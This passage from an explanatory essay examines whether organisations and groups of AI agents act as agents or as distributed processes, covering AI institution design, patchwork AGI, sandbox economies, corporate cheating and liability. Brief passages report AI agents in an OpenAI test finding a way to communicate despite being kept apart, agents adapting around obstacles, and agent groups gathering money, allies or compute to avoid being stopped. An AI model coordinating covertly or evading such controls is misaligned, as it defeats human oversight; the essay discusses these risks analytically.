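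Waites's design seems to conflict with the results of Shen and colleagues, whose agents overlooked ethical problems when they saw only part of a task, but the two systems differ in who could stop the work. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, the other agents could carry on without one that objected, whereas Waites's Corroborator can block the Composer's drafts. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 versions of the consultancy with different layouts, sizes, roles and connections, and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on structure, but none of these features gives an objecting agent the power to block a proposal.

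Giving reviewers the power to block work is not enough. In the software teams, reviewers could reject a colleague's code, but they tended to run the existing tests and approve it. For the chain's credit business, this suggests giving one agent or manager the complete plan, the power to stop it and the specific job of looking for harm to borrowers.

### Seven principles for AI institutions

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) offers a broader set of rules, based partly on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources. Its main example is a scientific journal in which AI agents write, review and edit the articles.

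| Principle | Rule for the journal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they use | Agents earn the right to submit articles by reviewing others | They write superficial reviews or collude |
| Authority is open to challenge | Editors keep their role by performing well, and authors can appeal | Established editors gather power |
| Different functions stay separate | Reviewers judge whether an article is sound separately from whether it is important | The separate parts coordinate badly |
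| Judgements are independent | Reviewers come from different operators and, if possible, different model families | Models with different names share the same errors |
| Others can correct mistakes | The journal rewards replication and revises its record | Agents make unproductive or strategic challenges |
| People set the direction | People choose research goals and agents choose methods | Agents pursue measurable progress and neglect unexpected discoveries |
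| The rules can change | Researchers compare sets of rules and revise them | Agents develop habits that get round the rules |

Törnberg separates what a group can do from whether it keeps to the purposes and limits that people have set. A rule that improves one can damage the other. For example, sharing more information might help agents make discoveries but also help them coordinate without permission. He proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks and resources under different rules, then measuring both their ability and their compliance. This would isolate the effect of the rules much better than comparing two companies, which also differ in staff, history and money. He runs a journal of this kind, MoltJournal, which follows five of the seven principles, but he reports no results from it.

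Rules that work for people may fail with AI agents. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) points out that agents have no career to protect and no professional pride, and that a "reviewer" reviews only because its instructions and tools make it. Liu compared seven ways of organising agents in a simulation of 8,000 tasks and also studied real language-model agents. Groups that imitated human organisations often did worse when each handover lost information or when members made the same mistakes. Groups did better with a lasting shared record that others could inspect.

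### General ability spread across many agents

The case for rules becomes stronger if a group can do things that none of its members can. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a very wide range of tasks about as well as people) might first appear in a group of more limited agents with complementary skills. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Researchers usually expect AGI to arrive as a single system. If it appears in a group instead, tests of the separate agents could miss what the group can do, as in the earlier example of a cyberattack that combines harmless abilities.

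Tomašev and colleagues propose "sandbox economies", markets in which agents deal with one another behind a barrier. Market rules would govern their transactions, and audits, reputations and oversight would limit the risks. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that the barrier can vary in how much it lets through. If it lets everything through, the agents are taking part in the ordinary economy. Agents for high-risk work might first have to prove themselves behind a sealed barrier. The electrical chain could first let its credit agents deal with simulated borrowers and rival lenders, although simulated borrowers might not panic or misread a contract as real ones do.

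Someone would still have to notice that a dangerous group was forming. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes its own institutions for AI agents, acknowledges that its system monitors only single agents and pairs, and cannot detect a cluster within the network that is turning into a more general intelligence.

### Who sets the purpose, and whether the group keeps to the rules

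Rules don't determine the purpose they serve. The chain could separate duties, reward criticism and hear appeals, and still use all of this to lend as much as possible. Törnberg therefore wants people to decide the purposes of AI institutions and the acceptable risks, and to answer for these decisions to those affected. He notes that an experiment can show whether agents keep to an objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate. Someone who starts with the rules still has to ask whose wishes count, though she may need less agreement about the answer. For instance, people who disagree about how much the chain should lend could still support a borrower's right to appeal.

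Groups may also work around the rules. Suppose the chain stops paying commission on loans to customers with low incomes, and these loans become rare. If the commission was the cause, the improvement should last. But if the chain is determined to win these customers, it may offer them rental contracts with the same payments and penalties. The number of loans would then wrongly suggest success, so the board should measure how much customers owe in total and keep doing so after the first good results.

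A rule that makes something impossible is usually harder to get around than one that forbids it. The Critic, for example, has no access to the sources. But such a rule only blocks the routes its designers thought of. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its July 2026 test apart, but they found a way to talk. Törnberg therefore wants researchers to attack their own institutions and watch for informal habits that the written rules don't mention.

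Competitive pressure of the kind Critch describes can defeat the purpose of a rule even if everyone inside the company obeys it. If the chain stopped making harmful loans, its former customers might borrow on the same terms from the shop across the road. To prevent that, the rule would have to apply to both lenders.

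## What goes wrong when the model is mistaken

People can mistake a distributed process for an agent or an agent for a distributed process, and the two mistakes waste effort in different ways. A lending rule that covers every shop in town works if competition causes the harmful loans, but if the electrical chain and the shop across the road are secretly working together to win poor customers, they will look for a way round it.

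| | People treat it as an agent | People treat it as a process |
|---|---|---|
| It is a collective agent | They try to change its goal or take away its means | They change a rule, and it reaches the same result another way |
| It is not a collective agent | They replace its leaders, and the old incentives produce the same result | They change the incentives, and the result changes |

Suppose commission causes the chain's bad loans, but the owners blame a greedy finance director and dismiss her. Her successor inherits the commission scheme, and the bad loans continue. If the chain were instead determined to win these customers, banning the commission would be the opposite mistake, because the chain could switch to the rental contracts mentioned earlier.

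Agency can be a matter of degree, so many real systems fall between the two rows. People can also do harm with the right model if they use it carelessly.

### Looking for someone in charge

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says his orders come from the bank, which gets its own from the East. The farmer asks whom he can shoot, and the driver says that maybe there is nobody.

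The blogger Scott Alexander called this kind of system Moloch in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch is a god in the Bible whose worshippers were said to sacrifice children, and Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* uses him to stand for modern civilisation. Alexander doesn't believe Moloch exists. He writes that picturing the system as an agent makes it obvious how far it is from being one. A reader who looks for a monster that wants the outcome finds only people who would prefer something else.

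One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month, so each farm would earn $700 if they all used one. But a filter saves its owner only $1, so each farmer is $299 a month better off without one. An investigator could therefore question all thousand farmers without finding one who wants the lake polluted.

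Personification becomes risky when readers don't know that it is a device. In Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, the writer is puzzled to find the name in a 2025 paper about AI. The Bible passages about Moloch didn't explain it, and the writer could trace it to Alexander and Ginsberg only through the paper's bibliography. A reader who stopped at the Bible would have pictured a being that demands sacrifices, which is nearly the opposite of what Alexander meant.

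Looking for a controller is still often worthwhile, because sometimes one exists. Companies that secretly fix prices, for example, also tend to blame the market. An investigator can read their emails and study their incentives at the same time, and she makes a mistake only if she refuses to act until she has found a culprit.

### Changing the stated goal but not the incentives

The American bank Wells Fargo set demanding sales quotas for its branch staff, and many employees opened accounts customers had not asked for. The bank told staff in ethics training not to do this and dismissed about 5,300 people over five years, but it kept the quotas. It did not announce that it would drop them until September 2016, after regulators and the city of Los Angeles had imposed penalties of $185 million. The bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised.

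Someone who assumed the code of ethics was the bank's goal would have expected the dismissals to end the practice. A defender of the agent model can reply that the code was never the goal, because on List's account a goal has to guide what an organisation does. An analyst who inferred the goal from the bank's behaviour would have concluded that the bank was aiming for more accounts, and would have looked at the quotas too. But the mistake is easy to make, because organisations publish their mission statements and rarely publish what they actually reward.

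### "The system decided"

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced fare after his flight. The airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. It argued in effect, before a tribunal in British Columbia, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

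An article on AIhub argues that calling software a moral agent merely because it works independently creates a way to deflect responsibility. It adds that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on unseen human workers, who may be left with the liability.

People can adopt the agent model and still reject such excuses. An employee is an agent, yet her employer usually has to pay for damage she negligently causes at work. List reports a referee's suggestion that the law could treat AI the same way. If a program acts unreasonably while serving its owner's purposes, the owner could be liable even though the program doesn't understand right and wrong.

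### People as cells of a larger body

The political danger is greater when the supposed agent is a whole society. *The Self-Organizing Society* (2017) compares society to a human body, whose trillions of cells neither know about the person they belong to nor care about her goals. It imagines a society organised so that its members spend their lives helping others, even if they care only about themselves. All power would serve society as a whole, and politicians would not need good character.

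If citizens are modelled as cells, a government can describe its critics as a disease and claim to be curing the body. It can also claim to owe nothing to the other people it harms, just as a surgeon owes nothing to the healthy tissue she cuts away to reach a tumour. In a passage Ramos quotes in *On the Implicit and on the Artificial*, Heylighen himself admits that picturing individuals as "little cells" recalls the totalitarian states of the twentieth century. *A few reflections on the quality of emergence in complex collective systems* (2015) observes that the parts and the whole are in greater harmony when the parts have little sense of individuality. But it calls a society "parasitic" if only some of its members benefit, so harmony alone doesn't show that a society is good for the people in it.

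The philosopher Karl Popper raised another objection in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In an open society, people try to rise and take one another's places, but a body's legs have no tendency to become its brain. Someone who thinks of society as a body may therefore mistake ordinary ambition or dissent for illness.

Heylighen replies that distributed control works best when members differ and make their own decisions. This gives a reason to protect the ant that leaves the trail, since the colony finds more food that way, but the reason would not hold if uniformity worked better.

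Herbert Spencer, who also compared society to an organism in the nineteenth century, had a stronger answer. In an animal, feeling is concentrated in one part of the body, but in a society every member can feel. He concluded that society exists for the benefit of its members, not the other way round. List's doubts about whether states are conscious support the same conclusion. We can treat a country as an agent to predict its foreign policy without letting its supposed interests outweigh those of its citizens.

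### Competition among copies

Heylighen's reply also depends on the members really being different. People who regard the economy as a process often assume this too, because they expect rival firms to limit the damage any one firm can do.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the applicants who could repay a loan. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse a particular good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use the same model and the same data, the chance is one in ten, because the other four lenders will also refuse any applicant whom one wrongly refuses. Whoever controls the model's training can also change all five lenders' decisions at once.

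Copies don't always behave alike, because lenders can give them different information and instructions. Such details changed prices in the experiments with pricing software. A regulator should therefore check how often the lenders disagree about the same applicants, because she can learn little from the number of firms.

### Missing a group that adapts

In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that two diesel Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than the law allowed, although such cars passed laboratory tests. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame. In December it began recalling about 500,000 cars to update their software, but new tests in 2015 still found too much pollution.

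That September, after regulators had threatened not to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected official tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. It later admitted that updates it had presented as improvements had made the cars better at detecting tests.

It was reasonable at first to treat the difference between laboratory and road results as an engineering fault, but faults don't usually get better at avoiding detection. AI agents can also adapt to obstacles, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CBS News that a swarm "changes approach when a door turns out to be locked".

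A defender of the process model could say that it explains Volkswagen's cheating well. The engineers had to meet a strict limit with a cheap engine, and officials tested the cars only in the laboratory. But an outsider would have had to know about the pressures inside the company to predict the cheating this way, and the company controlled most of that information. Someone who assumed only that Volkswagen wanted to keep selling diesels, whatever the tests showed, would have had a reason to distrust the repair.

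### Taking drift for fate

If nobody intends an outcome, it can seem that nobody can prevent it. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the system, but anyone who resists alone will die.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander's essay is too pessimistic, and that niceness could win if people were only 95 per cent selfish rather than completely selfish. The fish farms are a hard case for this reply. A filter costs its owner $299 after his own saving and benefits the other farmers by $999. If he values their money at 5 per cent of his own, their benefit is worth about $50 to him, so he still won't buy one. To buy one, he would need to value their money at about 30 per cent of his own.

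The farmers could do better by making an agreement. Suppose each pays $10 a month for an inspector, who fines any farm without a filter $400. A farmer with a filter then earns $690, and one who removes it earns $589. Even a completely selfish farmer would then keep his filter, though somebody has to organise the agreement first.

Countries did something similar under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The problem was easier than many others because few companies made the chemicals, and those companies could develop substitutes.

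People who use the process model need not be fatalists. Critch, for example, describes his processes partly to find ways to change them. But fatalism can be self-fulfilling, because a company that is certain its rivals will stop asking people to approve decisions has a reason to stop first.

### When nobody is answerable

The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes. Almost 200 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have made sure they were shut had gone to his next post. The captain had no warning light and assumed all was well because nobody had reported a problem. Managers on shore had turned down captains' requests for one.

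An inquiry found that the whole company was sloppy. Yet, according to *Group Responsibility* (List 2019), the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. A manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990 because the law then required proof that a senior individual was guilty.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this as a problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. The same can happen when many AI agents act together. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous AI may become too diffuse to have any force, especially if an agent has no identifiable owner.

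A related term is the "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by learning machines whose makers could not have predicted what they would do. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses the makers. He uses a broader definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, which has three conditions:

- Something that can act, but that we don't hold responsible, causes the harm.
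- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- A person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

*AUDITA* (2026) distinguishes between gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In the electrical chain, for example, there might be nobody to blame for a bad loan, nobody who could explain it to the customer, nobody who answered to the public for it, and nobody whose job was to prevent the next one.

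A gap in responsibility doesn't prove that a group is responsible. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre that injures people even though the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behave properly. The crowd is too loosely organised to blame, so the process model rightly leaves nobody answerable. The ferry company was different because it had managers, procedures and a choice about the warning light.

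### Three ways to assign liability

| Who is liable | What a court has to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The group | Its procedures or decisions caused the harm | A fine may hurt staff who did nothing wrong |
| Individuals | They knowingly contributed | Each contribution may be small, and junior staff may become scapegoats |
| The operator, whoever is at fault | The activity caused the harm | Careful operators also pay, and some AI agents may have no known operator |

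List argues for holding some groups liable in addition to their members. He thinks a company's actions belong to the company, much as a person's actions belong to her even though her visual cortex contributes to them. The company may therefore deserve more blame than its members do in total. Since 2008, British courts have been able to convict an organisation of causing a death through gross failures in how its senior managers ran it, without first convicting an individual. Under List's licensing proposal, a company unfit to be held responsible could not have run a ferry service.

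A process theorist can support fines for a different reason. Even if the company has no goals, a fine changes what its owners and managers gain from unsafe work.

Holding individuals liable works best when their roles are clear. List would look at the people who knowingly and willingly carried out an action, authorised it or designed the organisation. Voting complicates this. If five directors unanimously approve a harmful plan, no single director could have stopped it by voting differently, so a test based on who made the difference would clear them all. Under another test List mentions, a person contributed if their vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to pass the plan. Three votes would have been enough and two would not, so each director's vote is necessary in any set of three that includes it, and all five contributed.

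Even that test doesn't help if the directors vote only on the reasons and the company then does something none of them supports. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about decisions of this kind. If a procedure has no responsibility gaps and no "fragmentation", one person must determine the outcome. Fragmentation roughly means that different people answer for different parts of a decision. So a company that wants a single person to answer for everything may have to let that person make all the decisions.

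Courts can punish both the group and its members. The head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible for the cheating and that the company had not decided to do it. The company later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and American courts sent two employees to prison. Punishing only the engineers could have left in place the pressures that led to the cheating, while punishing only the company might have taught employees that they could cheat on its behalf without personal risk.

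Strict liability makes the operator pay for harm even if nobody was careless. List suggests it as a fallback for AI systems that can't be responsible themselves. Suppose the electrical chain's credit program has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing customers £5 million of losses, and £30,000 of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would save £50,000 a year in expected compensation, so a strictly liable company would have reason to pay for it. But if the company could pay only £1 million before going bankrupt, the expected saving would fall to £10,000, less than the testing costs. Insurance or a minimum level of assets, which List also proposes, would reduce this problem.

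In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Michael Da Silva argues that AI needs no special principles, because transferring an AI's liability to people or companies only applies existing principles of group responsibility. AIhub reports that the European Union has withdrawn a planned directive on AI liability. However, the EU's revised rules on defective products, which apply from December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of fault.

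Courts still have to find out what caused the harm. List cites a proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's data like a flight recorder. *AUDITA* proposes recording what each agent did so that investigators could trace a particular harm to its causes. Such records help whichever kind of liability applies, but they can't identify a wrongdoer if nobody did wrong.

### Which mistake is easier to notice and undo

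When people wrongly treat a process as an agent, the mistake tends to become obvious because they replace a leader and the same thing happens again. Repeated failure isn't always enough to reveal it, though, as Wells Fargo dismissed people for years without concluding that its incentives were at fault. Once a company accepts that its incentives are the problem, it can usually change them quickly. The worst exceptions are cases where people have gone to prison for something they didn't cause, or lost their freedom for the supposed good of society.

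Wrongly treating an agent as a process is often harder to detect, because the group can learn what observers check. Volkswagen made its admission about sixteen months after the university published its results, and had been selling the cars for years before that. A group that wants to keep going can also use the delay to gain money, allies or access to computers, which makes it harder to stop.

Assuming an agent is not always safer, though. If a process is moving quickly or is hard to reverse, it can do serious damage while people look for a culprit. If the electrical chain lets go of everyone who knows how to assess a loan, a new bonus scheme won't be enough to restore human approval later.

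Some precautions help under either model. The chain's owners could limit total lending, keep the power to stop the credit program and ask an outside firm to survey borrowers at times the staff can't predict. Predictable checks can be gamed, as when Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests that their software could detect but failed when researchers measured them on ordinary roads.
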